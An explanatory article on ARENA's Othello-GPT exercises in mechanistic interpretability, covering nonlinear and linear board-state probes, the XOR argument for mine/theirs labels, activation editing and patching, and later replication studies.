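# The ARENA Othello-GPT exercises: reading and editing a board state inside a transformer

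## The game, the model and what the exercises reproduce

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a free course in the engineering skills needed for AI safety research. One of its exercise sets covers Othello-GPT, a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network only on lists of moves and found that its activations nonetheless encode the state of the board. Neel Nanda then spent about twenty hours on a follow-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), and found a much simpler way to read and change the network's representation of the board. The exercises take students through his analysis. Both studies are examples of mechanistic interpretability, which uses a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes.

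### Othello

Black and White play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. Every move must capture at least one disc by what the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call outflanking. The player places a disc so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of enemy discs has the player's own colour at both ends, then flips the enemy discs. Whoever has more discs at the end wins, though winning doesn't matter for what follows.

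In this example of a small capture, a letter gives each square's row and a number gives its column, counting from 0. Black is to move and C0 is empty. White has a disc on D1, diagonally next to C0, and Black has one on E2, the next square along that diagonal. Black plays C0, and the disc on D1 turns black. If E2 had been empty, Black would have captured nothing on that diagonal, and C0 would have been legal only if it captured along another line. So the rule for a single line is an AND (enemy discs next to the new one, and a friendly disc behind them), and the rule for the whole move is an OR over up to eight lines.

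A single move can flip discs far from where it is played. If White holds A1 through A6 and Black holds A7, a black disc on A0 flips all six white discs. One move can also flip discs along several lines at once, and a disc in the middle of the board may change colour many times in a game. It is therefore hard to work out a square's colour from a list of moves. The disc may have been flipped since it was placed, so a person would normally replay the game from the start. It is far easier to tell whether a square is empty, since a square outside the central four is empty exactly when nobody has played there.

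### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence. The vocabulary has 60 words, or tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the central four start out occupied). After every move, the network predicts the next one. It is not given the rules, a board, or information about which squares are neighbours.

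Inside, each token first becomes a vector of 512 numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector that each of the eight layers reads from and adds to, with a separate stream for each move in the game. A layer has two parts. Its eight attention heads bring in information from the streams of earlier moves. Then its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of 2,048 neurons, works on each stream separately: a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a correspondingly scaled vector back. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the step through layer *l* as

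$$x^{l\_mid} = x^l + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}^h_l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l\_mid} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x^{l\_mid})$$

where *h* runs over the heads. At the end a last linear map, the unembedding, turns the stream into one raw score per move, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The plus signs in the formula matter a good deal for the exercises. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of separate contributions, and a student can ask how much each one puts towards a given move.

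Othello-GPT also cannot update the board one move at a time, as a programmer would, because a chain of 60 updates would need about 60 layers and the model has eight. It has to process every position in the game in parallel within those eight layers, and Nanda found it far from obvious how a transformer could do this.

The version in the exercises learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, played without strategy. Li and colleagues describe the games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, which would favour moves that leave more possible games open. Nanda instead describes a uniform choice among the legal moves at each turn, which fits better with his observation that the trained network gives all legal moves nearly the same probability.

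Li and colleagues took games that the network had not trained on and checked, at every step, whether its top-ranked move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second version, trained on human tournament games (about 140,000, with a fifth held out), had an error rate of 5.17%. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, they trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02%. Some boards from the missing quarter can also arise through other move orders, but the network receives only the moves, and it had not trained on any sequence that began with the excluded opening.

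### The puzzle of 2022

If the network hasn't memorised games, it may be keeping track of the board. The standard tool for checking is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Their linear probe computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

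so each of the three labels gets a score that is just a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the stream. Their nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They ran both on the trained network and, as a control, on one with random weights. The error rates, in per cent, after each of the eight layers:

| After layer | Linear probe, trained network | Linear probe, random network | Two-layer probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, random network |
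|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

Training the network barely lowers the linear probe's error rate, but it lowers the two-layer probe's from around 26% on the random network to 1.7% on the trained one, so the two-layer probe must be using something the network learned. Even the random network retains some usable information about the moves, since answering "empty" for every square would be wrong about 47% of the time.

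A probe's success doesn't establish that the network uses what the probe finds, so Li and colleagues went on to edit the activations. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the experimenter wants the network to act as if the disc were black. Call the desired board B′. The experimenter runs the network up to some starting layer, takes the stream *x* at the latest move, and changes *x* by gradient descent until the probe reports B′:

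$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here the loss 𝓛 measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α is the step size. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed. The next layer still uses information that the edit didn't touch, including the streams of earlier moves, so part of the old board comes back. The experimenter therefore edits again after that layer and after each later one, including the last. Starting at the fourth layer, which means five rounds of editing, worked best. In the earliest layers the board isn't represented reliably enough to edit, and near the end too few layers remain to turn the new board into new moves.

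They scored each case by taking the *N* highest-ranked moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on B′, and counting the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases with boards that can occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Over another 1,000 with boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have contained those unreachable boards, so the later layers must be applying something like the rules of Othello to whatever board the stream encodes.

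The only probe that could read the board was nonlinear, and edits made through it worked, so Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The edits support this conclusion less than they may seem to. Every gradient step adds a vector to the residual stream, and the probe's nonlinearity only makes the choice of vector depend on the stream's current value. A successful edit is good evidence that the network uses information the probe detects, but that information could still be encoded linearly.

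### Who computes the board?

Nanda first doubted the probe, because a nonlinear probe is itself a small network, and a strong one can do the computation that the researcher then credits to the model. At the extreme, it could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch. The control with random weights makes this unlikely here, since a two-layer probe can recover very little of the board when the activations carry only traces of the moves. But the control can't rule out that the network computes some simpler features and the probe combines them into black and white. Nanda was also wary of the gradient edits, because an optimiser can easily push activations far from anything the network normally produces. Even so, Nanda considered the legal moves that the model produced after the edits very strong evidence that the probe had found something real.

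The doubt rested on a general view called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store features as directions in activation space. On this view, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read a feature, and moving the activations along the feature's direction is enough to change it. The architecture alone makes the hypothesis somewhat plausible, because transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a matrix can pick out any combination of directions with little computation. Nanda and colleagues trace the claim to work on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, and in 2023 they still called it controversial and without conclusive evidence.

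Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample to the idea that models represent features linearly, which was worrying because linear features are much easier to reverse-engineer. By Nanda's account, Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, thought the nonlinearity was real. Olah's prediction held up. The residual stream linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and adding a vector is enough to edit that representation.

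### The exercise set

Callum McDougall created ARENA, which runs as an in-person programme in London and as free online material. In an account of the 2023 programme, O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that much of its interpretability chapter drew on Nanda's open-source work. The course's authors like to start a new exercise set from code that already runs, such as a public notebook. They first replicate the results and note whatever confused them. Then they split the code into functions for the student to write, ideally with one idea in each, and add explanations and tests. Places where an author got stuck tend to become hints, and a section should end in a result the student can look at, usually a plot.

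Nanda's post came with a notebook of this kind. The Othello set takes four tasks from it: training a linear probe for the board, editing the board through the probe, copying activations between two nearly identical games to find out which components matter, and working out what single neurons respond to. (These descriptions follow Nanda's published analysis, not the wording of the exercises.) Nanda worked in nearly the reverse order. Copying activations led to one odd neuron, which gave Nanda the idea for the probe.

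As of August 2026, the Othello-GPT set is numbered 1.5.3, according to *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), a learner's log that lists all twelve sets in the chapter on transformers. ARENA groups it under 1.5 with toy problems on matching brackets, modular arithmetic and superposition (how a network represents more features than it has dimensions). ARENA reorganised the chapter early in 2026 and added exercises on probing language models for truth and deception as set 1.3.1, so a student who works in order now trains probes on true and false sentences before training one on a board.

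The Othello set is probably optional for most students. ARENA's report on its May and June 2026 programme does not list Othello-GPT among the topics for the interpretability week. Kaieda also cites a note in the course's code repository that makes everything in the chapter after the first two sets optional, but cautions that the note may be out of date.

### Notation

The sources use slightly different labels for the same things, which can cause mistakes. Nanda names squares A0 to H7. Li and colleagues also use letters for rows but count columns from 1, so Nanda's C0 is their C1. Nanda's vocabulary has 61 tokens because it includes one for passing, which a player must do when they have no legal move.

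Layer numbering also differs by one, because Li and colleagues count from 1 to 8 and Nanda counts from 0 to 7. The stream "after layer 6" in Nanda's post is therefore x⁷ in the 2022 paper, and a neuron in Nanda's layer 5 is in the sixth layer of the network. Nanda and colleagues use "yours" for a disc that belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, and Nanda's post uses "theirs".

Nanda also published separate weights for the synthetic and championship networks in *Othello-GPT-Transformer-Lens*, converted for TransformerLens, his software library for looking inside language models. The analysis uses the synthetic network. The championship network is a poor substitute because even the two-layer probes of Li and colleagues never got below 9.4% error on it.

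## Training a linear probe for mine, theirs and empty

Li and colleagues' linear probe mislabelled at least a fifth of the board at every layer because it was trained to label pieces "black" or "white". In the first task, a student trains a linear probe to label them "mine" or "theirs" instead, and it labels almost every square correctly.

### Setting up the probe

The student first runs Othello-GPT on a set of games and saves the residual stream after one chosen layer. Each move of each game yields one training example, a vector of 512 numbers. The student then replays the same games in an ordinary Othello program to get the true board after every move, and relabels the black and white discs as mine or theirs. After the first move White is to play, so the black discs are theirs and the white discs are mine. After the second move the labels swap.

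Converting black and white labels to mine and theirs can take one line of code. Wong, in a blog post about replicating the work on a six-by-six board, stores black as +1, white as −1 and empty as 0, then flips the sign of every other board so that +1 always means theirs. This fails once a player has to pass and the opponent moves twice in a row, so Wong generated only games without passes. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, replicated the work on the full board and based the labels on which player was actually to move.

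As in 2022, each label's score is the dot product of the stream *x* with a vector of weights *w*. The probe has one vector for each label on each square, which makes 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights to learn. Training adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the probe gives the true label a low probability. The student then scores the probe on held-out games, counting a square as correct if the true label gets the highest probability.

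Nanda trained the probe on four million games, though he thought far fewer would do. He used the stream after layer 6 and the AdamW optimiser, with a learning rate of 1e-4 and a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of 1e-2. He dropped the first and last five moves of each game because the model behaves oddly there. For instance, the stream vector is about twenty times as long at the first move as at any other. Dropping these moves made his task somewhat easier than the one Li and colleagues had set.

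Nanda trained one probe on positions with Black to play and another on positions with White to play, keeping the black and white labels. "Black" therefore always meant mine in the first set and theirs in the second. The two probes were nearly negatives of each other. With its labels swapped, the probe for Black's turns also classified the squares fairly well on White's turns, though less well in the corners. Nanda later thought it would have been cleaner to train a single probe on all moves, with the labels flipped on one player's turns.

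Nanda also regretted choosing layer 6, but his post mistakenly names that same layer as the one he should have used. A reader asked in the comments whether he meant layer 4. He almost certainly did, since he says elsewhere in the post that the network has fully computed the board by that layer.

### Why black and white probes fail

Take one filled square. Let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be +1 if Black is to play and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then the product of the two:

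| Disc | To play | *m* | *t* | *m* × *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| theirs | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| theirs | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose the stream holds *m* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe for "black" computes some weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *d*, which has to be positive in the two black cases and negative in the two white ones:

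$$a+b+d>0,\qquad -a-b+d>0,\qquad a-b+d<0,\qquad -a+b+d<0$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives *d* > 0, and adding the last pair gives *d* < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. This is the XOR problem, a standard example of what a linear classifier can't learn. A softmax over three labels has the same limitation, because the probe ranks black above white when the difference between two weighted sums is positive, and that difference is also a weighted sum. For "mine", the weights *a* = 1 and *b* = *d* = 0 are enough.

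A probe with a hidden layer can avoid this difficulty. With four ReLU units, it can score black as ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) and white as ReLU(*m* − *t*) + ReLU(*t* − *m*). The correct colour then scores 2 and the other scores 0. Nanda speculated that the nonlinear probes of 2022 had learned something like this. They would need to read *t* from the residual stream, which seems easy, since a linear probe for the next player's colour was more than 99% accurate in Baldwin's replication.

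The argument also implies that a linear black/white probe should be right about 75% of the time. On average, about half the squares are empty, and a probe that recognised all of those and guessed the colour of the rest at random would reach that accuracy.

### Layer by layer

Nanda and colleagues ran the comparison properly for their 2023 paper. They trained a probe per layer on up to 3.5 million games, with a higher learning rate of 1e-2, and found that training levelled off after about 100,000 examples. On 1,000 held-out games, the accuracies in per cent were:

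| Stream | Linear, random network | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 37 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99 |
| x⁵ | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

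As a further baseline, they always guessed the most common colour for each square at that point in the game, without using the network. This was right 61.8% of the time.

The linear black/white probe is 75% accurate, as predicted, in every layer after the start. If the network also had a separate direction for "black", this probe would have found it. The mine/theirs probe is 99.6% accurate, so it misclassifies about one square in every four boards, compared with about 16 squares per board for the linear black/white probe. It is also slightly more accurate than the nonlinear probe, which has to learn the XOR as well.

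The table's mine/theirs column seems to run one layer ahead of the others, and its first entry, 90.9%, most likely comes from after the first layer. The stream x⁰ should hold only the latest move and its place in the sequence, and Nanda and colleagues found that a probe there could tell empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time, so a three-way accuracy of 90.9% at that point isn't possible. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network and got a similar 90.8% after its first layer, then 94.8%, 97.1% and 98.3%, with a peak of 99.5%.

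The random-network column looks too low. Always answering "empty" would beat 37%, and Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% from linear probes on a random network in 2022. Their result is the safer baseline, although they measured it with black/white labels, and it is still far below 99.6%.

Hazineh and colleagues also found a linear representation of the board in much smaller networks, down to a single layer with one attention head. But editing that representation in their one-layer networks barely changed the predicted moves, so a probe can read the board accurately even when the network makes little use of it.

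### From three vectors to two directions

To edit the board or interpret a neuron, a student needs single directions with clear meanings, and the probe supplies three vectors per square. Adding the same vector to all three changes every score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output as it was. Only the differences matter, and three vectors have two independent differences. Nanda uses

$$d_{\text{mine}} = w^{\text{mine}} - w^{\text{theirs}}, \qquad d_{\text{empty}} = w^{\text{empty}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^{\text{mine}} + w^{\text{theirs}}\right)$$

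and scales each to length one, since the length affects only how confident the probe is. Before that scaling, the dot product of *x* with the "mine" direction is exactly the log of the odds that the probe gives to mine over theirs. It is positive when the probe prefers mine and negative when it prefers theirs.

The "empty" direction is less clean, and Nanda admitted that its formula wasn't very principled. Suppose a square scores 1 for empty, 4 for mine and −8 for theirs. The probe classifies the square as "mine", which has the highest score. But the average of 4 and −8 is −2, so the value along the "empty" direction is 1 − (−2) = 3, which looks like evidence that the square is empty. In practice the formula worked well enough.

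Wong trained the two directions separately, with one yes/no probe for whether a square is empty and another, trained only on filled squares, for whose disc it holds. The "empty" probe did very well. The other was less accurate than subtracting the three-way probe's "mine" vector from its "theirs" vector, even though it was trained for exactly that question. Wong guesses that empty squares carry useful information, because a disc with hardly any filled neighbours can't have changed colour yet. Wong also found that the "empty" and "theirs minus mine" directions were close to orthogonal (at right angles), so a student can treat them as roughly independent.

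### What else a direction can pick up

A probe can be accurate without having found the direction that the network uses. Nanda suspected that a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the true direction might still classify well. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. During training, a probe learns to use any information that improves its predictions, and the state of one Othello square is often informative about others. For example, a corner can only be filled if at least one of its neighbours is. Wong observed that the mine/theirs directions of squares on the same line or diagonal overlap, probably because a single capture often gives them the same colour.

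Baldwin tried to turn the disc on A1 from white to black by pushing the stream along the direction for A1. This flipped B2 as well, and the network then wrongly gave the legal move B4 a low probability. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe had learned to use B2 as a hint about A1. Nanda's suggestions for finding better directions include stronger weight decay and forcing the directions to be orthogonal. It isn't obvious that they should be orthogonal, though, because letting some features overlap may help the network.

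The "empty" directions are the clearest example. Nanda noticed several layer-4 neurons that appeared to write "this square is empty" into the stream. This was strange because the network already computes which squares are empty in its first layer. The neurons' output weights matched the unembedding vectors for the same squares more closely than they matched the "empty" directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, so the neurons were probably raising the scores of moves to those squares. By layer 6, where Nanda trained the probe, the stream already contains partly computed move scores. A high score for a square is strong evidence that it is empty, so training mixes some of the unembedding vector into the "empty" direction. A probe trained on an earlier layer should have less of this overlap. The network itself may also use overlapping directions for "empty" and for move scores, since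 a move to a filled square is never legal.

Wong thinks the same kind of overlap explains why probes read the board less well towards the end of the network. When later neurons write move scores into the residual stream, they also disturb any board directions that point partly the same way.

### Is there a second copy of the board?

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundant representations. If the network stores the board twice, a probe might find only one copy. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a probe on the stream after layer 5 using 50,000 games, and it was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. For each square, they then removed the part of the stream that lies along the probe's two directions for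 that square, and trained a new probe on the same 50,000 games. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they describe as random, and they conclude that the representation is unique.

Singh and colleagues don't explain how they averaged to get 33%, so the figure is hard to interpret. It is the chance level only if all three labels count equally. Always answering "empty" is correct for about half of all squares. Li and colleagues give 53%, while a direct count for a full-length game gives about 47%, since 60 − *k* of the 64 squares are empty after move *k*. A properly trained probe shouldn't do worse than that, so either Singh and colleagues weighted the labels equally or the retraining went wrong.

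Equal weighting would also leave the result puzzling, because deleting one square's directions should leave most of the information about its neighbours in place. The neighbours give some indication of whether the square is filled, so the new probe should recover at least a little. The experiment is decent evidence against a complete second copy that a linear probe could read, but accuracies for each label would make it much more convincing. It also can't rule out a nonlinear copy.

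### Structure across squares

An ordinary linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated vectors, one for each pairing of a square with a label. Nothing in it records that C3 is next to C4, or that "mine" on C3 has anything to do with "mine" on F6. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the vectors share parts. Their probe learns one vector *r* for each square, one vector *f* for each label, and a linear map *M* that turns the stream into a small matrix. The score for label *c* on square *s* is

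$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top}\, M(x)\, f_c$$

so every square uses the same three label vectors. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, a little over half of what the ordinary probe needs. Two numbers per label suffice for the same reason that three probe vectors reduce to two directions. The learned label vectors even reproduce Nanda's choice, with one axis separating empty from filled and another separating mine from theirs.

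The split into squares and labels captures something that generic compression misses. To check whether the saving arose simply because the 192 vectors are compressible, Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe with a singular value decomposition, the standard way to approximate a matrix with fewer numbers. At the same size as the new probe, the compressed probe was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 50% more parameters than the new probe to reach 99%.

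The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the network was never given. Around 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances explain 54% of the variation in how similar two squares' vectors are. Some of that comes from the games, because nearby discs tend to share a colour. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors for the same boards, these distances still explained 24%. The rest seems to come from the network. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT builds its board out of square vectors and label vectors, and their method only works if the researcher knows in advance what structure to look for.

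### Networks that learn several games

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks of the same shape on variants of Othello, and linear probes for mine, theirs and empty worked in every network. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured row. In DelFlank, captured discs disappear, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. Iago keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. Each network learned either a single game or an equal mix of two.

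Chawla and colleagues trained a separate probe for each game in the mixed networks and compared the directions. For normal Othello and NoMidFlip, the average cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers, so the network represents the board almost identically in both games. For DelFlank it was about 0.67. For Iago it was 0.03, no better than chance, but rotating all the directions together raised it to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even random probes to a similarity of 0.68, so only the similarity above that level is evidence of a shared board. In a more persuasive test, they fed the mixed network a normal game, applied one fixed rotation to the residual stream partway through, and got nearly perfect predictions for the matching Iago game. This worked at every layer except the last, so the network had evidently learned one kind of board representation for both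 vocabularies.

A list of moves can be legal in two games and still produce different boards. The network trained on normal Othello and NoMidFlip kept track of both boards to some extent, and its directions for the two games differed mainly on squares where the rules often disagree. The network trained on normal Othello and DelFlank tracked only the normal board well. On move lists legal in both games, the probe for the normal board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, while the DelFlank probe was only 67% accurate. Such lists are extremely rare in DelFlank: of 20 million random games, only about 19 would still be legal in normal Othello at move 10. Representing the DelFlank board on these lists would therefore have done almost nothing to reduce the training loss. The researchers trained each network only once, so the exact figures could change with another random start.

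## Editing the board and patching between games

A linear probe can read the state of nearly every square from Othello-GPT's residual stream, but this doesn't show that the network uses the directions the probe found. The next two tasks test what the network uses by changing its activations. In a probe-based edit, the student tests a claim about what a direction encodes by moving the stream along it and checking whether the predicted moves fit the altered board. In activation patching, the student runs the network on two nearly identical games and copies an activation from one run into the other. This helps to find the components that matter, and it doesn't require a probe or a claim about what a direction encodes.

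Accurate probes sometimes give poor edits. Baldwin trained a second network on games in which players chose the legal move nearest a particular corner of the board 80% of the time. A linear probe could tell which corner a game favoured with 99% accuracy, but Baldwin found no edit along the probe's directions that fully reversed the preference. The probe may have got much of its accuracy from the discs, which pile up in the favoured corner. A probe on the original network, which had never trained on biased games, was 93% accurate.

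Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace one cause of such failures to the way researchers fit a probe. They studied probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, σ² is the activations' variance along it, *n* is the number of examples, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a slight correlation. In the language model Llama-2-7B, an unpenalised probe for people's birth years fitted the data best, but edits along its direction worked no better than no edit at all. With a well-chosen penalty, the edits cut the error by about half. Nanda's probes had a similar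 penalty in their weight decay, though they label squares instead of predicting numbers, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly.

### Flipping one square

Let *u* be the "mine" direction for one square, scaled to length one, and let *c* = *x* · *u* be the stream's coordinate along it. Nanda edits the stream at the latest move, after one chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

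$$x' = x - (1+s)(x \cdot u)\,u$$

Since *u* · *u* = 1, the new coordinate is *c* − (1 + *s*)*c* = −*sc*. With *c* = 3 and *s* = 1, the edit subtracts 6*u* and the coordinate goes from 3 to −3, so the probe now classifies a disc as "theirs" that it previously classified as "mine". Setting *s* = 0 makes the coordinate 0.

The edit changes the activation only along *u*, but some other squares' directions are not at right angles to *u*, so their coordinates change too. In the same example, the coordinate along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to *u* falls by 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, which could flip that square if its coordinate was small. This kind of overlap explains how Baldwin's edit of A1 also changed B2.

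Nanda's first attempt used *s* = 1 after layer 4 and worked well. Later cases needed some adjustment, with *s* ranging from 0 to 16, and one that failed after layer 4 worked after layer 3. Flipping F5 and F6 together, which should have made G6 illegal, had a weaker and more fragile effect. Part of the trouble may be that the formula scales the existing coordinate. With *s* = 1, a coordinate of 3 moves by 6, but a coordinate of 0.5 moves by only 1. Nanda suspected it would be better to set the coordinate to a fixed value regardless of its original size.

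The predictions after an edit were also imperfect. In an unedited game, each legal move had a log-probability of about −2 (e⁻², or 13.5%), roughly what each would get if seven moves shared the probability equally. Illegal moves were near −11, or 0.0017%. After an edit, some newly legal moves rose only to about −4, or 1.8%, which is around 1,100 times the probability of an illegal move but only about a seventh of that of the other legal moves.

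Nanda considered these case studies the weakest part of the investigation, although they were just the first few cases tried. One plausible reason for the shortfall is that the probe's directions, learned from the stream after layer 6, don't quite match those in use after layer 4. Another is that the network seems to spread its work over neighbouring layers. If layer 3 has computed most of the board, layer 4 may already use that partial result while it finishes the rest. An edit after layer 4 would then be too late to affect some of the computation, and layer 4 could partly undo an edit made before it.

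The redundancy that dropout encourages also makes the board harder to edit. The trained network probably has several routes to the same prediction, and an edit to one may leave the others intact. Later components might, for example, compensate when an earlier one changes, and Nanda found an apparent case of this while patching. The redundancy need not involve a second linear copy of the board, which Singh and colleagues looked for and did not find.

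### A test on 1,000 cases

Nanda and colleagues later replaced the case studies with a systematic test. They added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the stream at every layer, instead of reversing a coordinate. Each of the 1,000 cases consisted of a partial game and a target board that differed from the true board in one square.

The error count is the one from 2022: the illegal moves among the network's *N* highest-ranked plus the legal moves missing from them, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the target board. The two numbers are always equal, so each wrong move counts twice. The average errors per case were:

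| Edit | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient edit through the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 means one wrong move in every 20 cases, compared with about 1.4 per case without an edit. For flipping, the linear edit gives ten fewer wrong moves per 1,000 cases than the gradient edit, so the two are about equally good. The linear edit is clearly better for erasing, even though no game of Othello can produce the resulting position, because a board always holds *k* + 4 discs after *k* moves and an erased board has one too few.

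The error count depends only on how the moves rank. A newly legal move with a probability of 1.8% still ranks far above an illegal one at 0.0017%, so Nanda's incomplete edits would have scored perfectly if every move had followed this pattern. The near-zero averages are strong evidence that the directions control which moves the network treats as legal, but they don't show that an edited stream is as good as a natural one.

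The erasing result has another possible weakness. The "empty" direction for a square overlaps with the direction that raises the score of a move to that square, so adding it in the last layers may raise that score directly, without the model computing the move from the board state. This can't explain the whole effect, because erasing a disc also changes which moves are legal elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues also tried a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a square. Subtracting it for a newly flipped disc should make the network predict moves as if that disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, so this direction also affects the predictions, but editing along it is much less reliable than editing along the board directions.

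### Which layers respond

Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed reliably only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from before the edit remains in the stream, or that the network repairs its computation afterwards (the Hydra effect). An earlier example from Li and colleagues fits either explanation. They flipped C4 after the fifth layer, and their probe showed that it had flipped back after the sixth. The change persisted only after further edits.

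Repeating the edit at several layers makes it harder to tell where the network uses the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats the repeated edits of 2022 as an ensemble of edits at different layers, and notes that editing a single layer had some effect. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers of their networks because this gives the strongest effect, but they warn that it may push the activations too far.

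Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, ran the network on B, and replaced the residual stream after one layer with one that encoded the board after A. If the network used the board at that layer, its logits should have resembled those it gives after A. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, where the probe was close to its peak accuracy. By then the network has probably finished turning the board into move scores, so it no longer uses the board information, though the probe can still read it. A network with four layers and one attention head gave similar results.

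Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on simpler statistics late in the game. But when Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions after move 30, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112. The network must still be using the board at that stage, even if it also has other ways to find legal moves. The two teams edited different networks and measured success differently, but they most likely disagree because one edited a single layer and the other edited all of them.

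### Bigger changes and impossible boards

Baldwin retrained the network on five million games and flipped two discs with an edit in a single layer. The illegal moves disappeared from the predictions, and the newly legal moves were as probable as the other legal ones. Placing a disc on an empty square worked almost as well, even though in training every square outside the central four was empty until someone played there. The strength of both edits had to be tuned somewhat. Baldwin thought flipping ten or more discs this way was clearly infeasible, because each vector would also disturb other squares.

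Baldwin therefore tried to replace the whole board at once. The pseudoinverse of the probe's matrix turns a desired set of 192 scores back into a stream vector. This vector contains only what the probe can read, so replacing the stream with it erases the contents of at least 320 of the stream's 512 dimensions, including any partly computed move scores there. Baldwin ran about 28,000 tests that overwrote the stream in one game with the board from another, and measured how much probability went to illegal moves. The results were best after layers 4 and 5 (3 and 4 in Nanda's numbering), the same layers where Nanda's edits worked. After earlier edits, attention to the unedited moves mostly restored the true board. Later edits destroyed other information needed to choose moves.

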